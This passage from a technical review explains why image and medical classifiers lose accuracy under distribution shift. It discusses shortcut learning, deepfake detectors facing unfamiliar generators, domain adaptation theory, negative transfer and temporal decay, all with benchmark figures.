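| Camera traps (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 48.6 |
| Satellite images (accuracy in worst region) | 48.6% | 32.3% | 52.3% |

The best later scores are close to or above the 2020 comparison scores, but that doesn't mean the gap has closed. The gap is the difference between the same classifier's scores on familiar data and on a new domain, and the newer classifiers would presumably also beat the 2020 ones on familiar data. All three later methods also use unlabelled images from each new domain to adjust the classifier to it, which the 2020 models did not do.

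### Why accuracy falls

A classifier can lose accuracy in a new domain because it has learned a feature that predicts the label only in the source. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two systems combined, and 0.815 on images from a third, Indiana University.

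A network could achieve much of the 0.931 AUC on the two training systems without detecting signs of pneumonia. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gave an AUC of 0.861. They also showed that a network can tell which system an X-ray came from almost perfectly. This information doesn't help at Indiana, because all of the patients there are from the same place. Some of the apparent loss at Indiana was therefore not a loss of skill at detecting pneumonia, because the score on the training systems had overstated that skill.

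This sort of failure can happen even when the definition of pneumonia stays the same. A radiologist would label the images by the same criteria at all three places, so the true P(y|x) can stay the same while the shortcut stops working. The same thing probably happens with camera traps. Koh and colleagues suspect that their networks learned to associate particular species with particular backgrounds, which works only while the camera stays where it is.

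Accuracy also falls when the target contains inputs unlike any in the source. The five Dutch hospitals stain their tissue differently, and earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite found staining to be the main source of variation. In that work, randomly altering the colours of the training images could close the gap on a similar dataset, which suggests that the networks had failed because of unfamiliar colours rather than unfamiliar tumours.

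If missing inputs are the problem, training on more domains should help, and Kamakshidasan and colleagues found that it does. They increased the number of training cameras from 53 to 212, and macro F1 at new cameras rose by 11 points. Adding another 1,264 cameras, whose labels the benchmark normally hides, raised it from 37.8 to 44.4. More cameras also bring more photographs and more species. In the experiment with up to 212 cameras, they therefore tried choosing the smaller sets so that every species was always present. The small sets then did better than before, but adding cameras still helped. (Their classifier adapts to each camera using a few unlabelled images, so the figures may differ for one that does not.)

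Measured accuracy can also fall because sites label pictures differently. A camera trap takes a burst of pictures, and the animal may leave before the last one. According to Koh and colleagues, some ecologists label every picture in the burst with the animal's name, while others label the pictures taken after it left "empty". Suppose that 10% of the pictures at each of two sites were taken after the animal left, that the sites follow different practices, and that a classifier has learned the first practice perfectly. It will score 100% at the first site and 90% at the second, even though it detects animals equally well at both. If the site cannot be identified from the pictures, no single classifier can average more than 95% across the two.

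Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, each domain has a position c, and the rule that turns an image's content into a label has weights β₀ + cβ₁. Compared with the ideal predictor, which knows c, a single linear predictor fitted to all domains has an average extra loss of at least a constant times the variance of c, times a squared measure of how strongly β₁ affects the predictions. Letting the predictor see each image's style, such as its lighting or background, does not remove this loss if style only adds a fixed amount to each class's score, because the weight given to the content needs to change.

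A classifier can still rank cases as well as before when it moves to a new domain. In Kelly and colleagues' study of Google's mammography classifier, the AUC held steady at the London sites, but at the old threshold the classifier flagged far more women than the human readers did. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed this problem.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar generators

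Deepfake detectors had some of the largest losses in 2026 tests. In *PulseGuard*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) tested the released model of DeepFakesON-Phys, a detector that looks for the slight changes in skin colour that accompany each heartbeat. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.999 on face swaps. Harraq and Aldwairi tested it on talking-face fakes from seven generators, which animate a single photograph to match recorded speech. They measured an AUC of 0.576, with a range of 0.384 to 0.716 across the generators.

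The fakes came from new generators and were also of a new kind. A face swap starts from a real video and keeps some of the real person's pulse, whereas a talking face is made without a real video. Harraq and Aldwairi also blame the detector's old face-finding software, which crops badly when the head is turned.

They then trained their own pulse-based detector on talking-face fakes, as a rough target-trained comparison. Its per-video AUC was 0.842 on people who were not in the training data. If that is about as well as a pulse-based detector can do on these fakes, then 0.157 of the fall from 0.999 comes from the harder target and 0.266 from training on a different kind of fake. The split is approximate because the two detectors have different designs and their test videos were not exactly the same.

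Harraq and Aldwairi also left each generator out of training in turn. On short clips from the omitted generator, their detector's AUC averaged 0.754, compared with 0.826 when it had trained on all seven. An unfamiliar generator of a familiar kind therefore lowered AUC by about 0.07, much less than an unfamiliar kind of forgery did. This agrees with Biswas's results above, in which a detector trained on face swaps performed well on newer face swaps and poorly on other forgeries, whether old or new.

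Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on AI-generated video, reported in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* They collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and natural disasters, gave the first frame of each clip and a written description to nine video generators, and asked for a continuation. Seven published detectors had an average AUC of 0.842 on public benchmarks, but 0.546 on clips from the four open-source generators and 0.487 on clips from the five closed-source ones. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and generator, the AUC was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to score real clips as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

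Unfamiliar generators may not be the main reason for the drop. A generator called LTX appears in both the new test and the public benchmark that supplied the earlier scores for six detectors, although the versions may differ. Those six detectors averaged 0.82 on LTX videos in the public benchmark and 0.60 in the new test. The new fakes all begin with a real frame, which could make them harder to spot. Liang and colleagues also compressed the real and fake clips in the same way, which removes a difference that a detector might have learned to exploit.

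None of these seven detectors was trained on the new clips, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the clips' difficulty. Human reviewers recognized 68.6% of the open-source fakes but only 52.9% of the closed-source ones, which suggests that the closed-source clips, at least, are hard for people too.

### Does a better source score mean a better target score?

Developers usually have no labels from the target, so they choose the classifier that does best on the source. Miller, Taori and colleagues found some justification for this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They measured source and target accuracy for many models that differed in architecture, settings, amount of training data and length of training. For many shifts, including the WILDS camera and satellite tasks, the models that did better on the source also did better on the target, and the relationship was close to a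 straight line once the scores had been rescaled:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain. The constants a and b depend on the source and target but are about the same for every model.

If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 84% accuracy on the source will have about 69% on the target, and a model with 98% will have about 94%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 4 even though both models are on the same line. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that a new method is more robust to distribution shift, because any method that raised source accuracy to 98% would have produced it. A more robust method must have higher target accuracy than the line predicts from its source accuracy.

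Miller and colleagues found that the relationship was weaker for the tumour slides and for some artificial corruptions of images. In the original WILDS experiments, Koh and colleagues trained the tumour network ten times with identical settings but different random starting points, and the standard deviation of accuracy at the fifth hospital was 6.4 points. Some of the ten networks did well everywhere, but neither the source scores nor the scores at the fourth hospital reliably showed which ones.

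Liang and colleagues report another failure, a rank correlation of only 0.26 between the old and new scores of the six video detectors that had scores on the same public benchmark. This figure depends heavily on one detector, UnivFD, which fell from second place to last. Without it the correlation is 0.70, but with so few detectors neither number is strong evidence. A more informative result is that no detector was consistently the best. Two of the seven came first on four generators each, and a third came first on the remaining one.

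The relationship between source and target accuracy presumably holds when the same abilities help in both domains, and breaks down when an ability helps only in the source. A pneumonia network that got better at recognizing which X-rays came from Mount Sinai would score higher on the two hospital systems it was trained on, but no higher on X-rays from Indiana. If networks differed mainly in how much they relied on this shortcut, the one with the highest source accuracy could have the lowest target accuracy.

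One precaution is to choose between models by testing them on a third domain, separate from the training and target domains. Koh and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as testing them on data from the training domain. They note that an earlier study of other datasets found the opposite, perhaps because it had fewer domains and they differed more from each other.

### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

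OpenAI trained its CLIP model to match pictures with their captions, using a very large collection of both from the web. CLIP can classify images without further training by choosing the class name that best fits each one. Developers can also fine-tune it (continue its training) on their own labelled data. Because its original training pictures were so varied, one might expect CLIP to lose little accuracy in a new domain.

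Fine-tuning CLIP does help. Kamakshidasan and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized version on the source data alone and scored 35.2 at new cameras and 39.4% in the worst satellite region, compared with 31.0 and 32.3% in 2020. Model size seems to matter at least as much. One adaptation method, L2C, scored 35.2 at new cameras with the medium-sized CLIP and 48.6 with a larger one. A method built on a more conventional network reached 38.3, higher than the fine-tuned medium-sized CLIP.

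These scores are accuracy levels, not gaps between familiar data and new domains, and scores on familiar data have been rising too. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tested several ways of fine-tuning CLIP on the same two tasks. Without fine-tuning, CLIP did poorly on both. Fine-tuning raised its scores substantially, and several recent methods raised the scores on familiar data further. One of them, WiSE-FT, did very well on familiar data but improved less in the new domains.

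General-purpose multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, do not reliably detect deepfakes either. The best one that Liang and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from an earlier generation of Google's models. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real clips and on fakes, was 63.4%, ranging from 54.3% to 74.5% depending on which generator made the fakes.

The tests that pretrained models pass may also not be tests of new domains. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, argue that the pretraining data probably covers many standard benchmarks. For example, a benchmark might train a classifier on photographs and test it on sketches, but sketches are not a new domain for CLIP if its pretraining data included millions of them with captions. Son and colleagues don't demonstrate the overlap directly, but they cite a 2024 study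 in which CLIP's performance on other distributions fell when researchers retrained it on cleaner data.

Their own evidence comes from two experiments. In one, they fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging one score for how unusual its images were and another for how unusual its class names were. CLIP tended to do worse on more distant datasets (a correlation of −0.756). The image score alone had a correlation of only −0.099, compared with −0.608 for the class-name score, so CLIP seems to have had more trouble with unfamiliar categories than with unfamiliar-looking images.

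In the other experiment, the researchers tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a benchmark of sketches, clip art, paintings and other image styles. They continued CLIP's training on ordinary captioned images while pushing it to represent DomainNet pictures the same way as random noise. Accuracy fell to 53.0% on clip art and 45.5% on sketches, compared with 67.0% and 57.2% for a control model given the same extra training without the forgetting. ImageNet accuracy also fell, by about three points.

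This shows that CLIP's performance on DomainNet depends on knowledge that training can remove, but it probably exaggerates how poorly CLIP would perform if it had never seen such pictures. A model that had never seen sketches would still recognize some of the shapes in them, whereas this one had learned to treat sketches as noise.

Overlap also matters more for some uses than for others. A shop classifying product photographs like the millions already on the web benefits from CLIP's training on similar images, so a benchmark that reflects this advantage is not misleading. A hospital whose scans have never left its own computers can't count on the same advantage. For that hospital, the camera-trap and satellite tasks are probably a better guide than sketches and clip art, because CLIP's poor results on them before fine-tuning suggest that its web training data helped little.

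## Can a classifier be adapted to a new domain, and when does that backfire?

A hospital whose scans look different from a classifier's training data can still try to adapt the classifier, using unlabelled scans, a few labelled ones, or only a rough idea of how its patients differ. Every adaptation method assumes that something stays the same between the training data (the source) and the hospital's data (the target), and adapting can lower accuracy when that assumption is wrong.

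### A bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier h can do in a new domain:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The first term is the error rate on the source, which developers can measure. The second, ½d, measures how different the source and target inputs are for the type of classifier in use. Any two classifiers that the learning algorithm could have produced disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all such pairs. Developers can estimate it without labels. λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier can achieve, so it is large when no one classifier does well in both domains.

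The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint classifier, h*. h can be wrong on the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the errors of h* on both domains.

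The bound is often very loose. In the earlier example with inputs of kinds A and B, we allow only rules based on kind. Under the covariate shift, the source error is 6%, ½d is 60% and λ is 15%, so the bound on the target error is 81%, while the true error is 9%. Under the concept shift, the inputs do not change, so ½d is zero, but λ is 22%. The bound is then 28%, and the true error is 16%.

The bound is more useful for showing what adaptation cannot fix. Many methods shrink d by transforming the inputs so that source and target look alike, but this does not help if λ is large. In the earlier example where "cat" and "dog" swap labels, d is zero, but any classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target, so λ is 100%. Without target labels, developers cannot measure λ or discover the problem.

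λ is constant only while the features are fixed, although *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) calls it a "problem-specific constant". Once a method replaces the inputs with new features, λ becomes the combined error of the best classifier that uses those features, and it can rise as d falls. Suppose a method gives the X-rays of two hospitals exactly the same distribution of features. Any classifier that uses those features will then flag the same share of X-rays at both hospitals. If 34% of the X-rays show pneumonia at one hospital and 1% at the other, as in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, the classifier's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 percentage points.

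### Why unlabelled target data may not be enough

A low λ means that a classifier suited to both domains exists, but developers may not be able to find it. Suppose that at the source hospital every tumour patch is dark and crowded with cells, and every healthy patch is pale and sparse. A rule based on darkness and a rule based on crowding would each classify every patch there correctly. At the target hospital, some patches are dark and sparse and the rest are pale and crowded, so the two rules disagree on every patch. Developers could not tell which rule is right by collecting more unlabelled patches, but they could with one correctly labelled patch.

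Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, use a geometric version of this example and prove a general result. They assume that at least one of the available ways of representing the inputs keeps all the information needed on the source, places target inputs near source inputs, and gives nearby inputs the same label in both domains. Developers can check the first two properties using labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but they need target labels to check the third. If some representation has the first two properties but not the third, every learning algorithm fails on some labelling of the target that is consistent with all the available data.

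Unlabelled data can still help despite this result. If every target patch had been darker than any source patch but normally crowded, darkness would have failed the second check, and the developers could have chosen crowding without any target labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that adaptation succeeds, given enough data, whenever every representation that passes both checks also has the third property. This can happen even when the raw inputs of the two domains do not overlap at all, a case where divergence-based bounds are pessimistic.

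When labels from the new domain are necessary, a few may be enough, because they are needed only to identify the right representation, and the source data can supply the rest of what the classifier needs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues derive a sufficient number of labels that grows with the complexity of the set of representations, but only logarithmically with the amount of source data.

### Reweighting the training examples

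Under covariate shift, developers can imitate the target by counting some source examples more heavily than others. The justification is an identity:

average loss on the target = average over the source of [P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)] × loss

Because P(y|x) is the same in both domains, the ratio in brackets simplifies to P_T(x)/P_S(x), which does not involve the labels. The usual procedure has three steps:

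1. Train a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, using equal numbers of each. Call its estimated probability that x came from the target D(x).
2. Give each source example the weight D(x)/(1 − D(x)), which equals the ratio if D is accurate.
3. Retrain the original classifier to minimize the weighted error.

In the covariate shift example, where the share of A rises from 20% to 80%, each A gets a weight of 4 and each B a weight of 0.25. A thousand source examples with these weights give only about as much precision as 300 unweighted ones, because most of the total weight falls on the 200 A examples.

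Reweighting matters most when a model is too simple to fit every kind of input and must trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others. In the example, the original rule already picks the best label for both A and B, so reweighting would not change it. Reweighting also cannot help with inputs that are missing from the source. No set of weights will make employment records of people aged 25 or under informative about people in their sixties. If P(y|x) has changed, the weights are wrong. In the concept shift example, they would all equal 1, so the method would leave the classifier unchanged.

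### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate carry over to the target, so the share of cases it flags there reveals the new class frequencies. Suppose that 30% of patients at the source have a disease. On held-out source data, the classifier flags 80% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. At a new hospital, it flags 45% of all patients. If π is the unknown share of ill patients there, then

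0.45 = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.35/0.7 = 50%. With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each true class to each predicted class. The shares of predicted classes on the target equal this matrix times the true class frequencies, so multiplying the predicted shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the frequencies.

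The developers can then correct the predictions without retraining. The odds of disease have risen from 30:70 to 50:50, so they multiply each patient's predicted odds by 7/3. A predicted risk of 40% becomes about 61%, which crosses a 50% threshold. If they prefer to retrain, they can weight ill patients in the source data by 0.5/0.3 and healthy ones by 0.5/0.7.

A weak classifier makes the estimate unstable. In this example, the calculation divides by 0.8 − 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes π by 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 55% of ill patients and 45% of healthy ones, the same error would change π by 10 points.

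*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) describes the main alternative, a maximum likelihood method. The method starts with a guess at the class frequencies, corrects every predicted probability to match, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which this method often did better than the matrix method. Because it uses the full probabilities and not just the decisions, it presumably depends more on good calibration.

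Both methods assume pure label shift, but Lang and Liu point out that COVID-19 changed the symptoms of patients whose disease was already known. They relax the assumption by letting P(x|y) change by a factor h(x) that is the same for every class. This has the same product form as the factorizable joint shift described earlier. They prove that unlabelled target data still determine the new class frequencies if, among other conditions, every class occurs in the target. If a pandemic changed the symptoms of one disease but not another, it would violate the looser assumption too.

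### Learning features that look alike

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues argued that adaptation depends crucially on choosing good features. Later methods train a network to find features that have the same distribution in both domains. The best known is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, a label classifier predicts the class from those numbers, and a discriminator predicts the domain from them. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the domains apart, and adjusts the extractor to keep the labels predictable and make the discriminator fail. If training succeeds, the features contain what is needed to predict source labels and little that identifies the hospital or camera.

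DANN treats every source example as relevant to the target. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) shows how this fails when some are not. Suppose the source includes a kind of input whose labels follow a rule that doesn't apply in the target. The extractor has to match the source and target features, so it gives some target inputs features similar to those of the irrelevant source inputs. The label classifier then labels those target inputs by the wrong rule. Developers can't detect the mistake without target labels, because the features match and source accuracy is high.

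### Using a few target labels

Developers with a few labelled examples from the target domain can fine-tune the source classifier on them, usually in small steps to avoid undoing the source training. They can update the whole network, only its last layer, or a small added network called an adapter.

Developers can train a classifier on source and target data together, minimizing α × target error + (1 − α) × source error. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues analysed the trade-off between a large but inaccurate source dataset and a small but accurate target one. With few target labels, a low α avoids overfitting to them, and α should rise as labels accumulate. A later bound by Ben-David and colleagues is always at least as tight as a bound for training on the target data alone or for weighting the two errors equally. A tighter bound does not guarantee that mixing the data will produce a more accurate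 classifier.

A little target data can help a lot. In the WILDS tumour experiment, adding one slide produced a 12-point gain. But a handful of labels is too few to check reliably whether adaptation worked. With 50 test labels, the standard deviation of measured accuracy can reach 7 points, so a harmful adaptation could easily look like an improvement.

### Negative transfer

Wang and colleagues define negative transfer by comparing an algorithm with itself. Let A(S, T) be the classifier that algorithm A produces from the source data S and whatever target data T is available, and let A(∅, T) be the classifier it produces from the target data alone. Negative transfer occurs when

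target error of A(S, T) > target error of A(∅, T)

and the difference between the two sides measures how bad it is. They reject a comparison with the best possible target-only method, because a different algorithm might win for reasons unrelated to the source.

They trace negative transfer mainly to differences between the joint distributions of source and target. In an extreme case, the source inputs look just like the target's but their labels are random, so learning from them will almost certainly harm performance on the target. The amount of labelled target data also matters. More labels improve the target-only classifier, which leaves less room for source data to help and makes it more likely to hurt. But they also help an algorithm identify which parts of the source are relevant. Zhang and colleagues also list poor data quality in either domain as a cause.

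With no labelled target data, A(∅, T) is little better than guessing, so almost any source passes the test. A hospital that already has a working classifier should therefore also compare the adapted version with the unadapted one, a stricter test than the definition requires.

Wang and colleagues guard against negative transfer by filtering the source data. They train a discriminator on inputs paired with their labels to recognize source examples whose labels would be unusual in the target, then give those examples low weights. They added the filter to six existing methods, and it improved all of them and largely avoided negative transfer, even with very poor source data. However, most of the benchmark domains were too similar to show negative transfer clearly, so the researchers had altered the data to make them differ more. The filter also needs enough labelled target examples to learn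 which pairings are normal.

Zhang and colleagues review roughly fifty approaches. Some estimate how similar the domains are and reject the source if they differ too much. A popular measure compares the average features of the two domains, but it ignores labels, so a source with similar inputs but the wrong labels would pass. Other approaches build a guarantee into the training objective. One of these, SAFEW, starts from a baseline trained only on labelled target data and maximizes the worst-case improvement over it. The guarantee depends on the assumption that some weighted average of the source models gives the right answers.

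### Wildlife adapters that did worse abroad

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) give a clear example of negative transfer in large pretrained models. They trained separate adapters for CLIP and two related models, Long-CLIP and BioCLIP, on about 231,000 camera-trap pictures from the Serengeti. They then tested the models on pictures from the southwestern United States, divided into two sets by camera location. The table gives accuracy on each set.

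| Model | Unadapted | With an adapter trained in Africa |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.1% and 34.7% | 27.5% and 16.2% |
| Long-CLIP | 42.4% and 37.6% | 30.4% and 18.7% |
| BioCLIP | 21.1% and 14.5% | 14.2% and 8.6% |

The adapted figures are averages over 100 training runs, with standard deviations of 1.5 to 3.4 points, so chance does not explain the losses. Faulty adapters do not explain them either. CLIP with its adapter scored 84.8% on new Serengeti pictures, and when Santamaria and colleagues trained the same kind of adapter on American pictures, it scored 79.5% and 69.1% on the two American sets.

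The African and American data differ in species as well as scenery. The African data has 46 classes and the American data has 16, and the models handled the new classes by matching pictures to a new list of names. The adapters may therefore have failed because they had specialized in African animals, not because the backgrounds or lighting changed. An adapter moved between two American parks with the same species might do much less harm.

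Training on African data did not always hurt performance. WildCLIP, which updates CLIP's whole image network, scored 41.6% and 37.5%, slightly better than unadapted CLIP. A version trained with a penalty for forgetting reached 43.7% and 40.2%. Both versions scored only about 69% on the Serengeti pictures, so they had specialized less than the adapters.

Santamaria and colleagues' own method, WildIng, adds written descriptions of each picture and species. It scored 50.1% on the first set and 40.0% on the second, with settings chosen using training and validation data. Untrained Long-CLIP reached 46.7% and 37.2% when its class names appeared in phrases such as "a camera trap image of a" followed by the species, so most of WildIng's advantage over Long-CLIP on the first set did not come from training. WildIng also relied on species descriptions from ChatGPT. With descriptions from any of three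 other language models, it scored below 30% on the first set, worse than unadapted Long-CLIP.

### Does training on several domains help?

Domain generalization trains a classifier on several domains, without target data, in the hope that it will work on others. Some methods, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), look for features whose relationship to the label is the same in every training domain, so that one classifier using those features is the best choice in all of them. CORAL matches the covariances of the features across domains. Other methods alter the training images or average a network's parameters from different points in training.

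Jiang and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2025 that question whether invariance methods consistently beat well-run standard training. In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected mixed results from five image benchmarks. In each benchmark, researchers leave out one domain at a time, train on the rest and average the accuracy on the omitted domains.

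| Benchmark | Standard training | Methods scoring lower | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 84.2% | 4 of 29 | 89.1% |
| VLCS (four photograph collections) | 77.3% | 4 of 24 | 80.0% |
| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 67.6% | 13 of 24 | 73.5% |
| TerraIncognita (camera traps) | 47.8% | 13 of 23 | 53.7% |
| DomainNet (six image styles, 345 classes) | 44.0% | 20 of 27 | 47.5% |

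Most methods did better than standard training on the two benchmarks with the fewest classes, but most did worse on DomainNet, by far the largest. Averaged over all five benchmarks, CORAL was 0.4 points better than standard training and IRM was 2.6 points worse. Some recent methods did better on every benchmark, and Wei and colleagues' own method was the best on all five. Their method pulls together the features of same-class images from different domains while keeping them close to those of the original pretrained network. But Wei and colleagues took most of the other methods' scores from the papers that introduced them, so the scores do not come from a single controlled experiment.

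The outcome of such comparisons can depend on how researchers choose between models. Developers have to choose without target labels, but a researcher who reports the run that did best on the target will find a gain even if the method does nothing. Koh and colleagues' repeated runs of the tumour network had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the fifth hospital, so the best of five identical runs would beat the average by about 7 points.

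Wei and colleagues avoided this problem in their main tests by choosing models on a held-out 20% of the source data. On the tumour slides, their method scored 96.7% and standard training 88.7%, but the 8-point gain may not come entirely from the new method. Their method trains with stronger random colour changes than usual, whereas the standard-training score in their OfficeHome comparison comes from a network trained with ordinary ones. They give few details of how they ran the slide test. If they did the same there, the colour changes alone could explain part of the gain, because staining is a major difference between hospitals.

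How much a new method appears to help can depend heavily on the baseline. *MorphGen* (2025) trained on slides from one hospital at a time. Standard training averaged 62.4%, standard training with altered images averaged 85.5%, and the paper's new method averaged 95.4%. The new method beat the first baseline by 33 points and the second by about 10.

Standard training on several hospitals has produced an even wider range of results. The 67.3% at the fifth hospital in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* came from a network trained from scratch and chosen using only data from the training hospitals. Wei and colleagues' baseline, which started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, reached 88.7%. In *HypCBC* (2026), standard training reached 94.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points over five runs. The three alternatives it listed scored between 92.7% and 94.1%, and the paper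 describes its own method as within the standard deviation of the best. If the tests are comparable, Wei and colleagues' method is less than 3 points better than the best of these standard training results.

Other recent gains on the slides are smaller or come from weaker networks. *All Centers Are at most a Few Tokens Apart* (2025) reserved one hospital for choosing settings and improved mean accuracy by up to 2.6 points. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) compared methods fairly by using the same small network for each, and its new method was the most accurate at the held-out hospitals. It is unclear whether that advantage would hold with a large pretrained network.

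Jiang and colleagues report gains on satellite and camera-trap images, but their method, LADDER, also uses unlabelled target data. It trains a separate classifier for each source domain on shared features, measures how close the target's visual style is to each source's, and averages the classifiers from the closest domains. On the satellite images it scored 50.2%, compared with 46.7% for standard training. Averaging all the source classifiers equally, without using target data, scored 49.7%, so the style matching added only 0.5 percentage points.

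On the camera traps, LADDER raised accuracy from 42.3% with standard training to 61.7%, but macro F1 only from 11.2 to 11.6, so nearly all of the improvement was on common species. The baseline was also low. Jiang and colleagues trained on only 64 cameras, whereas Koh and colleagues' standard classifier, trained on 243, reached 71.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 31.0. The test procedures differ, but if a park can get labelled pictures from more cameras, they may well help more than a better method.

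## How fast do classifiers lose accuracy as time passes?

To measure how a classifier's accuracy changes over time, researchers run a chronological test, training it on data up to some date and testing it on later data. Any drop in accuracy may be partly due to the later examples being harder to classify.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) runs chronological tests on six tasks. Four are to predict a pupil's sex from a yearbook portrait, the use of a building or piece of land from a satellite image, a Huffington Post article's topic from its headline, and a research paper's subject from its title. The other two use the diagnosis and treatment codes from a hospital stay, one to predict whether the patient will die in hospital and the other to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 15 days.

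The table gives the results of standard training. Scores are accuracies, except for hospital deaths, where the score is AUC. For the last column, Yao and colleagues trained on data from the whole period and tested only on the later years.

| Task | Training years | Test years | Score on training years | Score on later years | Later years, trained on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photos | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
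| Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Hospital readmission | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Hospital deaths (AUC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.910 |
| News headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| Research papers | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

AUC falls by an average of 0.115, or about 15% of the starting score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which is higher than the relative drop on any of the six tasks.

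Even 11.5 points is probably more than a typical classifier would lose. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets that showed a substantial drop. They then tried several dates for splitting each dataset into training and test data, and kept the one that produced the largest drop. As with WILDS, the results can't show how often such losses occur.

The last column suggests that old training data caused most of the loss on five of the tasks. On yearbook photos, for example, a classifier trained on all periods scored 15 points higher on the later years than one trained only on the earlier ones. Readmission is the exception, because adding data from the later years lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%. The 12-point drop on that task may therefore have little to do with the age of the training data. Yao and colleagues nevertheless report a large gap on every task and conclude that harder examples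 were not the cause. The comparison may also overstate the accuracy of the classifiers trained on all years, because the test set, as described, includes every example from the later years, and some of those may also have been in the training data.

Classifiers lost accuracy at very different speeds. The headline classifier lost 9 points within three years, while the satellite classifier lost 4 within five. The headline classifier had already lost more than 5 of its 9 points by the first year. Its accuracy averaged 70.4% over the three years after training and was 68.7% in the worst of them, so it can't have been above 74% in any of them.

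Accuracy doesn't always keep falling as time passes. Classifiers trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, possibly because fashions had moved back towards an older style.

One group can also lose much more accuracy than these averages show, as happened with Africa in the WILDS satellite test, which used the same collection of images.

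### Do other training methods age better?

Yao and colleagues compared standard training with 12 alternatives. Some were invariance methods such as IRM and CORAL, which treated overlapping runs of years as domains. Four were continual learning methods, which train on one period after another. None of the alternatives beat standard training on all six tasks, and none beat it on satellite images.

On each of the other five tasks, the best alternative beat standard training by 0.8 to 5.1 points. But four different methods were best across those five tasks, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to use. Some of the gains may also be due to chance, because standard training's standard deviation across three runs was 6 points on yearbook photos and 9 on hospital deaths, which is more than the best alternative gained on either task.

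Training on the years in order had the most variable results. The simplest version, which continues training on each new year's data without a safeguard against forgetting, raised accuracy on research papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, but lowered accuracy on satellite images by 10 points and the AUC for hospital deaths by 0.10. Yao and colleagues point out that this kind of training favours the most recent years, which should help when the data changes gradually. The more elaborate continual learning methods were no better overall. Many of them were designed to stay accurate on old data, which did not count towards the results in this test.

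### Testing every cutoff against every period

The results in *Wild-Time* depend heavily on the date that separates training from testing. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, avoid choosing one date by trying them all. They divide the data into periods and train a separate classifier for each cutoff i, using all the data up to and including period i. They then test every classifier on every period j and put the scores in a matrix:

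Mᵢⱼ = score of the classifier trained up to period i when tested on period j

The diagonal cells, where i = j, give the score on held-out examples from the last training period. The future cells, where j > i, give the scores on periods after training ended. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the future cells.

For the yearbook photos, they used 104 years between 1905 and 2013 and filled in a matrix for each of 21 networks. They trained 12 of the networks from scratch. The other nine were pretrained encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features), which they froze before training a final layer on the portraits. The table shows five of the 21. Guessing would score 50%, so the last column shows what share of its advantage over guessing each network lost.

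| Network | Last training year | Future years | Decay | Share of advantage lost |
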